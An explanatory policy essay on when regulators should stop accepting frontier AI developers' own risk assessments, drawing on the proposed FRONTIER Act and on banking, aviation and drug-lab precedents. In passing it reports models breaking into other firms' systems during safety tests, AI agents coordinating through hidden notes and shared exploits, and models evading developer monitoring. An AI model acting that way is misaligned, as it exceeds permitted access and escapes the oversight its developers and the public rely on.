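# When should a frontier AI developer lose permission to assess its own risks?

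## What it means to rely on a developer's own risk assessment

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before one of these companies releases a model, its own staff test whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a biological weapon or running a large cyberattack. They then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments mostly accept the developer's judgment, with decent reason, because the developer has the model, the computing power and the people who know how to test it. But the developer also stands to lose a lot of money if it concludes that the model is too dangerous to release. The question is what should end this acceptance for a particular developer, how far a law can specify the grounds in advance, and whether the developer should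 then lose permission to assess its own risks automatically or only when an official decides.

### What a self-assessment contains

A self-assessment is a developer's own judgment of how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would put frontier AI developers under federal oversight, gives a usable list of the parts, each of which a large developer would have to cover in a published "frontier AI framework."

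The developer starts by choosing thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must cause the harm by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

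Next the developer tests whether the model has reached a threshold. Testers rely on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a test today may pass it with a better prompt, so a negative capability finding (a conclusion that the model lacks a given dangerous ability) depends partly on how hard the testers tried.

The developer then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or guarding its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. Finally, the developer reviews all this and decides whether to release the model and whether to use it inside the company. Internal use usually starts before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

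A regulator that accepts a developer's conclusion that a model is safe to release also accepts every judgement the developer made to reach it. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at "gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon", tests its model, concludes that the model is below the threshold, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. An outsider could object that the threshold is too high, the tests were too weak, the safeguards can be bypassed, or the developer should have waited anyway.

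### Reliance, permission and revocation

A regulator relies on a developer's risk assessment when it accepts the developer's judgment in place of its own or an outsider's. To an observer, this looks like inaction. The developer reports that its model is below the risk threshold, and the model goes on sale without the regulator testing it or sending anyone else to test it.

A government can still be relying on a developer's own risk assessment even when others check much of the developer's work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor might confirm that every promised test took place on schedule, but the government would still be relying on the developer's judgment about which tests and thresholds were right.

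A permission makes this acceptance formal: the regulator grants it, attaches conditions, and can take it back. The clearest example is in banking. Regulators require a bank to hold capital, a cushion of its owners' money, in proportion to the riskiness of its loans and trades. The bank measures that riskiness with a standard formula unless its supervisor lets it use its own statistical model. In Canada, the national banking supervisor, OSFI, sets out the approval procedure in *Assessment of Regulatory Capital Models for Deposit-Taking Institutions (2027)*. The bank submits the model's documentation, a self-assessment and a report from its internal auditors, and it compares the model's forecasts with actual results over a set number of quarters. OSFI can approve, approve with conditions, pause some applications, or decline. When an approved bank buys another firm's portfolio, it applies the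 standard formula to that portfolio until it has approval to do otherwise. Later changes to a model need a new application if they would lower the measured risk by more than a threshold, which the bank itself sets. Each year the bank's chief risk officer confirms in writing that the approved models still meet the minimum requirements. The comparison with AI is limited because a bank can check its forecasts against results every few months and can use the standard formula if it lacks approval, while nobody has a standard formula for how dangerous a frontier model is.

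Revoking permission means that the regulator stops relying on the developer's assessments. The developer can, and presumably should, keep testing its models, but its conclusions are no longer enough to establish whether a model is safe. The regulator has to rely instead on its own tests, an outside organization's judgment, or a rule that treats a model as dangerous until somebody other than the developer shows that it is not.

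Neither a fine nor an order to fix a fault takes away a developer's permission to assess its own risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that knowingly misstated its risk assessments in a published report could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. After paying, it would assess its next model as before. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction requiring a developer to carry out an audit it had skipped, but after the audit the developer's judgment of danger would carry as much weight as before.

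An order to stop a model is far more drastic, but it is not revocation either. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's lead sponsors, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Once the order expired, the developer would go back to judging its own models.

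Revoking a developer's permission to assess its own risks can be less severe than a stop order, since the model may stay on sale while someone else redoes the assessment. It can also affect more models, because doubt about the developer as an assessor extends to models it has not built yet.

### Objective triggers and automatic triggers

A trigger is an event or finding, named in advance, that starts a review or ends reliance. Calls for "clear triggers" tend to confuse being objective with being automatic. A trigger is objective if two competent observers with the same evidence would agree on whether it has occurred. It is automatic if its consequence follows without a further decision by an official.

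The FRONTIER Act contains all four combinations. These provisions illustrate only how a trigger connects to a consequence, because none of them ends reliance on a developer's assessments. The Under Secretary in the table is a new Commerce Department official for AI security, and the verifier is an outside organization that the Under Secretary licenses to assess developers.

| | The consequence follows without a further decision | An official decides whether to act |
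| --- | --- | --- |
| **Observers would agree whether it happened** | A large developer's registration lapses. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it files again. | Someone steals a very large developer's model weights. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment. |
| **Observers could reasonably disagree** | The Under Secretary finds that new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. The verifier must lose its licence. | The Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary may suspend it. |

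The obsolete-methods case is the most likely to look odd, since an official has to find that the verifier's methods are obsolete. Once the official makes that finding, the verifier automatically loses its licence. But an official who wanted to spare the verifier could still do so by never making the finding, so attaching a mandatory consequence to a vague ground only moves the discretion to an earlier point.

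The registration case has a different weakness. Whether a company has filed a current statement and paid its fee is about as objective as a legal question can be. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a lapse is almost no evidence of whether the company can tell if its model is dangerous. An objective trigger is easy to write, but it is hard to write one that also tracks whether the developer's judgment deserves trust, which is what the regulator cares about.

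Some criteria are also more objective than others, sometimes within one definition. The bill's list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report, includes unauthorized access to model weights, which investigators can usually establish from the evidence. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Two experts could agree that the model had deceived its developer and still disagree about whether the deception demonstrated such an increase in risk.

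### The law in December 2026

Three American states have enacted laws aimed at frontier developers: California (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. California's law, which is typical, requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties if the developer fails to do so. The California and New York laws also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

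None of the three statutes is a permission scheme on that description. A developer does not apply to the state for the right to assess its own models, so the state has not granted anything it could withdraw. The statutes make self-assessment compulsory and partly public, which is a real change from relying on companies' goodwill, but the developer still judges how dangerous its models are.

The federal government has been hostile to state rules of this kind. Schmidt reports in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* that the Trump administration issued an order signaling a move towards deregulation and federal preemption (when federal law displaces state law) weeks before several major state AI laws took effect on January 1, 2026.

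A later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026), deals with frontier models directly. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government therefore forms its own view of a model's cyber abilities, but its early access to an unreleased model under the framework depends on the developer's consent. The order also bars reading this part of it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which fairly explicitly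 prevents agencies from basing a formal permission on this order.

In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code, to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory writes a safety framework, assesses its models against it, and sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office does not license signatories as assessors. The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers in reserve. It can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The evaluation power comes closest in either jurisdiction to ending reliance, because the Commission's judgment replaces the developer's. But the Commission uses it model by model, and the developer keeps assessing everything else.

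None of these regimes grants a developer a formal permission that a regulator could revoke. Relying on a developer's own risk assessment is the default, and no conditions attach to that reliance itself. This makes it harder to end for one developer while others keep it, and in the United States doing so would probably take new legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It began as part of a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as covering subjects from workforce development and AI literacy to cybersecurity and international standards. The frontier provisions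 then became a stand-alone bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on July 23 in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The bill sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. It counts revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added at this tier |
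| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months |
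| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act would reduce reliance on self-assessment mainly for very large developers. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, but within those limits the developer would choose its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them. Only a very large developer would have an outside verifier assess whether its whole approach is adequate. The verifier would look for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that definition would take a great deal of judgment, because it contains no objective trigger.

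After each of the verifier's reports, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate, which would go to the Under Secretary with the developer's own report. The verifier would also have to file a supplemental report if new information undermined an earlier favorable finding. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Otherwise, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The bill sets no penalty for an unfavorable opinion itself, although it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

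Under the bill, the Under Secretary would license verifiers and would have to revoke a verifier's licence on any of several listed findings. Developers would need no licence to assess their own models, and the bill has no procedure for declaring that a particular developer's assessments no longer count. Such a procedure would be a new addition to the bill, but it could borrow much from the verifier provisions.

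The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which says the clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their generally applicable laws, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring enforcement actions. But a state probably could not experiment with ending reliance on a particular developer's own risk assessment.

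The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a July 23 referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. As of early September, it listed no later action. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee drafting session that month and for new language on containing AI systems. His push followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

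The November elections then went heavily to the Democrats. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement-related activity in the coming year, and suggests that AI companies use the weeks before the new Congress to prepare for inquiries. Bipartisan sponsorship may help the FRONTIER Act in a chamber that has changed party control, but the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

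## The case for fixed rules that end reliance automatically

If Congress writes a procedure for ending reliance on a developer's own assessments, it could leave officials almost no discretion. The law would name an event, and once that event happened, the developer's assessments would stop counting, whether or not officials liked the timing. The argument for this approach comes from work on bank supervision that was not about AI. Its account of how regulators behave applies fairly well to AI, but the argument also depends on having something good to measure, which is much harder to find in AI.

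### Why regulators put off acting

Suppose an official starts to doubt that a developer tests its models properly. Ending reliance on the developer means finding somebody else to do the tests, fighting a rich company that will complain to Congress, and holding up a product that many customers want, possibly including other parts of the government. If the official waits, probably nothing terrible will happen that quarter. More evidence is usually coming, too, so waiting is easy to justify. Each delay can be reasonable on its own, but together they can last far longer than anybody would have chosen at the outset.

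The developer can see all this, so it will offer a partial fix and ask for another three months. Under a rule set in advance, the official cannot grant extra time, so the developer gains little by asking. The rule should also affect what the developer does earlier, because a company that expects to lose its permission at a known threshold will try to stay well clear of it instead of preparing to negotiate.

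Bank supervisors use the term forbearance for this kind of delay, in which a regulator knows about a problem and does not act on it. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, reports that 1,617 American banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions closed or received financial assistance between 1980 and 1994, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Analysts often cited excessive forbearance as one of the causes. Deposit insurance made the delay more dangerous. A bank that had nearly run out of its owners' money could make a risky bet, keep any winnings, and leave the losses to the fund that repays depositors. Extra time was therefore most valuable to the banks closest to failure, which also had the strongest reasons to take such risks.

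*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, examined how regulators handled 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. The regulators could choose among many enforcement actions, but they tended to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, this approach did not raise the bank's capital or correct the underlying causes. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest actions available.

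These findings are suggestive, but the regulators chose which banks to treat firmly and may have been firmer with the ones they expected to recover. It is also easier to say in hindsight that regulators should have acted. According to the inspectors general, the Treasury concluded the same year that it was difficult or even impossible to tell whether regulators had delayed inappropriately.

The examiners' accounts are more telling for AI. In a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, they said they struggled to persuade the managers of profitable banks, or their own superiors, that problems could lie ahead. By the time losses proved them right, there was little left to save. A frontier developer with a popular model and no catastrophe on its record is in much the same position as those profitable banks.

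### A trading desk that loses its model

Banking also has a rule that almost automatically ends a permission to self-assess. As in the Canadian example described earlier, the permission lets a bank calculate its capital with its own model instead of the standard formula. Under *Internal models approach*, a standard from the Basel Committee, the international body that coordinates bank regulation, each trading desk (a group of traders running one line of business) must pass two tests to keep using the model.

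The first test is a count called a backtest. Every day the bank's model produces two loss forecasts for the desk, one that losses should exceed on only 1 day in 100 (the 99th percentile) and one that they should exceed on 1 day in 40 (the 97.5th percentile). The bank compares the forecasts with the desk's actual result and with a hypothetical result, which is what the desk would have made if it had held the previous evening's positions. A day with a loss beyond the forecast is an "exception." The bank counts exceptions separately for the actual and hypothetical results and uses the larger count. A day for which the bank cannot produce a figure is also an exception, so the bank cannot lower its count by losing data.

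Over a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions at the 99th percentile and about six at the 97.5th. The desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99th percentile or more than 30 at the 97.5th within 12 months. Both limits are nearly five times the expected number, so an accurate model is unlikely to exceed them through bad luck alone.

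A model that leaves out important risks can still pass the backtest, for example if its forecasts are very cautious. The second test, profit and loss attribution, is meant to detect such omissions. The bank compares the daily profits and losses that the risk model calculates for the desk's positions with the hypothetical results from the systems traders use to price those positions. If the risk model accounts for what drives the desk's profits, the two series should look alike over 250 days.

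The comparison uses two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree when each ranks the days from worst to best, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two series' cumulative distributions. It can reveal that a model ranks the days correctly but understates every gain and loss.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence |
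| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | The desk keeps the model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | The desk keeps the model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk loses the model |

A desk that fails either test has to use the standard formula for all its positions. A desk in the red zone can use its own model again only after it has returned to the green zone and has met the backtest limits over the past 12 months. If less than 10 percent of the bank's capital requirement for market risk comes from desks that pass, the bank is no longer eligible to use its own models at all.

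Few triggers could be more objective or automatic than this one, but it needs 250 results a year and a standard formula to fall back on. Neither exists for a developer's judgment that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon.

Even here, the Basel Committee left supervisors some discretion. The bank also backtests a model of its whole trading business, and 10 or more exceptions almost certainly indicate a problem. The supervisor then automatically raises the bank's capital requirement, but decides whether to withdraw the model. Supervisors can also let desks keep their models if a market upheaval makes accurate models fail at many banks at once, though the standard reserves this for "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances."

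Banks also kept bargaining, but now over the rule itself. *Final FRTB internal model rules get mixed reviews* reports that the Committee's final version lowered the hurdles for two key modelling tests, and that some bankers warned parts of the tests were still too difficult to pass. National authorities then had to put the standard into law. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* turned the attribution test into a monitoring tool until the end of 2029, so until then a European desk can fail it without losing the use of its model. LSEG's *Regulators reassessing the FRTB internal models approach* describes a similar American proposal from March, under which failing the test would have no automatic consequence for three years. The Bank of England has also proposed a three-year monitoring period, up from the one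 year it had previously planned. FIN.'s *PRA consults on final Basel 3.1 element* says the purpose is to gather data to confirm the test's calibration before it affects capital.

These decisions may well be sensible. The European Commission says that several desks had difficulty passing the test even where their failures did not necessarily reflect faults in their models, and a test like that should be fixed before anyone relies on it. But the Commission also acted because competing jurisdictions had already softened the test and it did not want European banks to be at a disadvantage. A country that wrote a strict automatic rule for AI developers would soon face the same argument.

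Supporters of fixed rules can reply that bargaining over a rule is better than bargaining over an individual case, because it happens in public consultations and a weaker threshold applies to every firm. That seems right for banking, which has thousands of firms. It is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has so few very large developers that anyone choosing a threshold would know roughly which companies it would catch.

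### Prompt corrective action

The United States has tried a fixed rule for much longer, and through a severe crisis. In 1991 GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force regulators to act when a bank engaged in specified unsafe practices. The earliest tripwires were meant for banks that still looked healthy. Regulators objected that the system would constrain their decisions, that things like management quality could not be quantified, and that they needed to consider the facts of each bank. GAO answered that tripwires would reduce discretion without eliminating it, and that numerical measures were feasible.

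Congress adopted a version of this later in 1991, in two parts. One part, known as prompt corrective action, tied mandatory steps to a bank's capital. The other told regulators to set standards for matters such as management, loan quality and earnings, some of them numerical. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards. The regulators then issued guidelines that let them decide when to act, and most of them rarely used this part of the law. Prompt corrective action was most of what remained automatic.

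Prompt corrective action sorts banks into five categories by capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the thresholds that applied during the 2008 crisis. The first two ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, with Tier 1 counting only the most solid kinds of capital. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
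| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Possible limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stricter limits |
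| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank's worst capital ratio decides its category. A bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalized if its leverage ratio is 3.5 percent. Regulators can move a bank down a category for unsafe practices, after notice and a chance for a hearing. They can also delay closing a bank, but only if its main regulator and the FDIC both agree and document why another course would cost the insurance fund less. This is a useful model for exceptions to automatic rules because no agency can spare a bank on its own or without a written reason.

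The law did badly at its main goal, which was to prevent losses to the insurance fund from the vast majority of bank failures. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the bottom three categories. By the end of the period, 270 of them had failed, all at a cost to the fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and 30 were open and out of trouble. A further 25 banks failed without ever falling into those categories.

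The fund's median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process, and 29.1 percent for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the process seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. This comparison is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because one group has only 25 banks and the banks in both groups had operated under the rule for years. FDIC officials think banks often hold extra capital to stay away from the thresholds. If so, the rule may have prevented some failures, which a comparison of failed banks would not show.

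The clearer problem was that capital ratios fell only after a bank was already in trouble. When borrowers stop paying, the bank's earnings fall, but its capital shrinks only when it writes the loans down. Banks also report these ratios themselves, so a bank that is slow to admit its losses will look healthier than it is. Nearly half of the banks that failed had spent two or fewer quarters in the undercapitalized range. Forty percent of the failed banks that went through the process skipped the first threshold and entered at a lower one.

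Researchers had predicted this. GAO cites a 1996 study by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, which found that capital was likely to trigger intervention only after examiners already knew about a bank's problems. It also cites a 1995 study by David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King, which found that most banks at significant risk of failure in the late 1980s would not have counted as undercapitalized under the new rule.

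A better formula was available. GAO built a statistical model from warning signs that researchers had identified in the 1990s, such as unpaid loans, weak earnings and a shortage of assets the bank could sell quickly. It added a measure of how concentrated the bank's lending was. Using figures from early 2008, the model gave about a 20 percent chance of failing within a year to the banks that later failed without triggering the rule, and 3 percent to healthy banks. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) recommends a simpler early warning, based on a bank's ability to cover its nonperforming assets. Either could serve as an objective trigger, but would produce more false alarms. If the GAO model's 20 percent estimate is accurate, about four in five banks with that score would survive the year.

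Regulators were always free to use their judgment and act before the capital ratio fell, and they often knew enough to do so, but they often acted late. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28 percent received none until their last 90. Those figures later improved to 22 and 8 percent. The inspectors general judged regulators somewhat less harshly, finding that in most sampled cases regulators took formal action before the bank was undercapitalized, though after its finances had started to decline.

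So the crisis is evidence against both this particular trigger and waiting for officials to act. Once the trigger took effect, it mostly removed the bargaining, as its supporters had hoped. The inspectors general found that regulators generally took the required steps, closed the worst banks promptly, and had less room for forbearance. Federal regulators told GAO that the rule helped state officials, who were often under heavy pressure to give failing banks more time, to close them. But some officials and an industry group said that large banks with too little capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or time to recover. Very large AI developers would probably have the same advantage, especially if governments had come to depend on their models.

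For AI, the lag is the most worrying part of this record. The triggers that are easiest to define objectively depend on harm that has already happened, so they would probably come late, as the capital ratios did. Careless testing or managers overruling their safety staff would show up earlier, but these resemble what bank regulators said nobody could measure.

### The FRONTIER Act's list for verifiers

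The FRONTIER Act would apply some of this thinking to the independent verifiers that assess AI developers, not to the developers themselves. The U.S. House bill lists six findings that would require revoking a verifier's license. The Under Secretary would have to put these into licensing regulations within 180 days of enactment. Several of the findings refer to the "plan" a verifier submits with its application to explain how it will assess developers.

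| Finding that requires revocation | What someone still has to judge |
| --- | --- |
| The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Whether an error is serious enough to be material |
| The verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | How much the departure mattered |
| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | Whether a new funder or a new hire, say, is enough |
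| Models it verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation | Whether the models' benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Which methods still work |
| It has failed to comply with its duties under the bill's verification section | Very little for a late report, a lot for a poor assessment |

Revocation is mandatory in every row, but most of the findings, such as the one about obsolete methods, require judgment. None of the listed findings resembles a count of 12 exceptions. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on revocation, which suggests that its drafters did not expect the findings to be obvious.

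The last finding comes closest, because some of a verifier's duties have deadlines, such as the seven days it has to file a supplemental report. But the finding does not require the failure to be material. Read literally, it would cost a verifier its licence for filing one report a day late. Few officials would want to do that to an otherwise good verifier, particularly if there were only a handful of verifiers, so a rule that is too harsh on minor breaches can bring back forbearance by tempting officials not to make the finding.

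The finding about unsafe models has an exception for a verifier that flagged the fault. The verifier keeps its licence if it can show that one of its reports identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective actions, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry them out, not because of any deficiency in the verifier's own work. For example, if a verifier warns that a model's safeguards against weapons requests are easy to bypass and proposes a fix that would work, but the developer ignores it, the verifier keeps its licence. It would lose the licence if it had missed the weakness or proposed a fix that was too weak.

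This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to put bad news in writing early. It may also encourage them to recommend every fix they can think of, since a long list protects them if something goes wrong.

The bill has no such list for developers, which need no licence. If a model turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, the bill would require the verifier that missed the problem to lose its licence, but the developer that made the same mistake could keep assessing its own models.

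Most of the list could easily be adapted for developers. A developer could lose its permission if its published framework was materially misleading, if it did not follow the framework, or if it judged an unsafe model to be safe. The exception is harder to adapt, because a verifier can only recommend a fix, while a developer that finds a fault can fix it or hold the model back. A developer that found the fault, recorded it accurately and released the model anyway would have shown good testing but poor release decisions. The people writing a fixed rule would have to decide in advance whether that is enough for the developer to lose its permission.

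## The case for leaving revocation to the supervisor's judgment

If a developer tests its models well but releases a faulty one anyway, a supervisor with discretion could decide how to respond after learning what happened. It could ask who decided to release the model and whether the safety staff had objected. It might then keep accepting the developer's test results but stop accepting its release decisions. A fixed rule would probably force the supervisor to accept both or neither.

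Bank regulators made a version of this argument when they objected to GAO's tripwires. Applying it to AI developers extends their argument, but it may be stronger there, because nobody has watched hundreds of AI developers fail and learned the warning signs.

### Why a list of triggers goes wrong

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A fixed trigger based on such breaches would treat these cases alike, however objective it might seem, but Nolan (2026) describes quite different events in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. At OpenAI, AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, then shared partial exploits and handed out work. At Meta, an outside testing firm called Irregular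 misconfigured the test and unintentionally gave the model internet access. Irregular said Anthropic's case involved the same type of mistake. A supervisor might reasonably see the OpenAI case as evidence about whether a developer knows what its models are doing, and the Meta case as evidence mostly about a contractor.

Even counting incidents takes judgment. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests in July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviors and were not separate incidents. The total would exceed a limit of ten incidents if the supervisor counted each action, but not if it counted each behavior. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safety classifiers, so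 it is unclear how much a supervisor could infer about the developers from either count.

A developer that looks hard for faults will find more of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announces a program through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. If a law ended reliance on a developer's own risk assessments after some number of confirmed jailbreaks, Anthropic would be worse off than a competitor whose record was clean because it never asked for them.

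Companies can also work around a fixed measure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes this point about computing power, which several laws and bills use to decide which models to cover. A developer can arrange its training to stay under the threshold. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power, and further training after the main run can change a model's abilities at little cost. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats computing thresholds as an example of misspecification, a term from AI safety research for a stated goal that fails to capture the real one.

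A developer has even more control over the numbers that would decide whether it keeps its permission, because it designs the tests. If it could lose permission for wrongly finding that a model lacked a dangerous capability, it could word its findings more vaguely ("we saw no clear evidence of substantial help") so that later evidence could hardly contradict them.

These are good reasons to think that any list will be wrong in some cases, but weaker reasons to think that officials will do better, since the officials who practiced forbearance with failing banks had plenty of discretion. De Mooy herself wants published thresholds as a first screen, with other evidence alongside them, rather than letting officials decide freely.

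### Any reason the regulator considers appropriate

American aviation law gives the supervisor about as much discretion as a law can. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes people outside the agency to do some of its checking, including doctors who examine pilots and engineers who review designs. *Certification of Representatives*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the FAA end a person's authorization if it finds that they have not properly performed their duties, if it no longer needs their help, or "for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate". The last ground is broad enough to cover the others.

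That provision (14 CFR 183.15) covers only individuals. Companies such as Boeing hold an Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, under which their own employees carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. The equivalent CFR provision for companies, *Transferability and duration*, is just as broad. It lets the FAA terminate or temporarily suspend an ODA "for any reason", and poor performance is only one of the examples it lists.

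An ODA closely resembles the permission an AI law might create. The company employs the people who judge its product, and the regulator formally accepts their judgment until a stated date. Because the FAA does not have to prove a breach, it can act on a pattern of small concerns that would not amount to a violation. It can also withdraw permission for one function and leave the rest in place.

### Three conditions for a laboratory

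Medicines regulation is much stricter about when the regulator may stop trusting an assessor. Before a drug company tries a new drug on people, laboratories test it on animals and in other ways, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on the results. FDA's *Disqualification* sets out the rule for ending that reliance (21 CFR 58.202). The head of the agency may disqualify a laboratory only after finding all of the following:

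1. The laboratory broke one or more of the regulations for such facilities.
2. The breach adversely affected the validity of its studies.
3. Lesser measures, such as warnings or rejecting individual studies, have not produced compliance or probably will not.

A laboratory that filed a signed form late would meet the first condition but not the second. If it replaced dead animals without recording it, it would probably meet the second as well, but the FDA would still have to explain why rejecting that one study was not enough.

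The head of the FDA has some discretion in deciding whether the evidence justifies proposing to disqualify a laboratory. But if the FDA makes all three findings after giving the laboratory a chance for a hearing, it must issue the disqualification order.

Disqualification is a close match for revocation. The laboratory can keep running tests, but unless it has been reinstated, the FDA will not consider any study begun after the order as support for an application. The FDA may also presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable, and the drug company that relied on them may then have to show that the problem did not affect them. The drug company must still hand over any results that other rules require, even if they no longer count in its favor. An AI supervisor would want the same arrangement, because a developer it no longer trusts may still be the first to discover that a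 model is dangerous.

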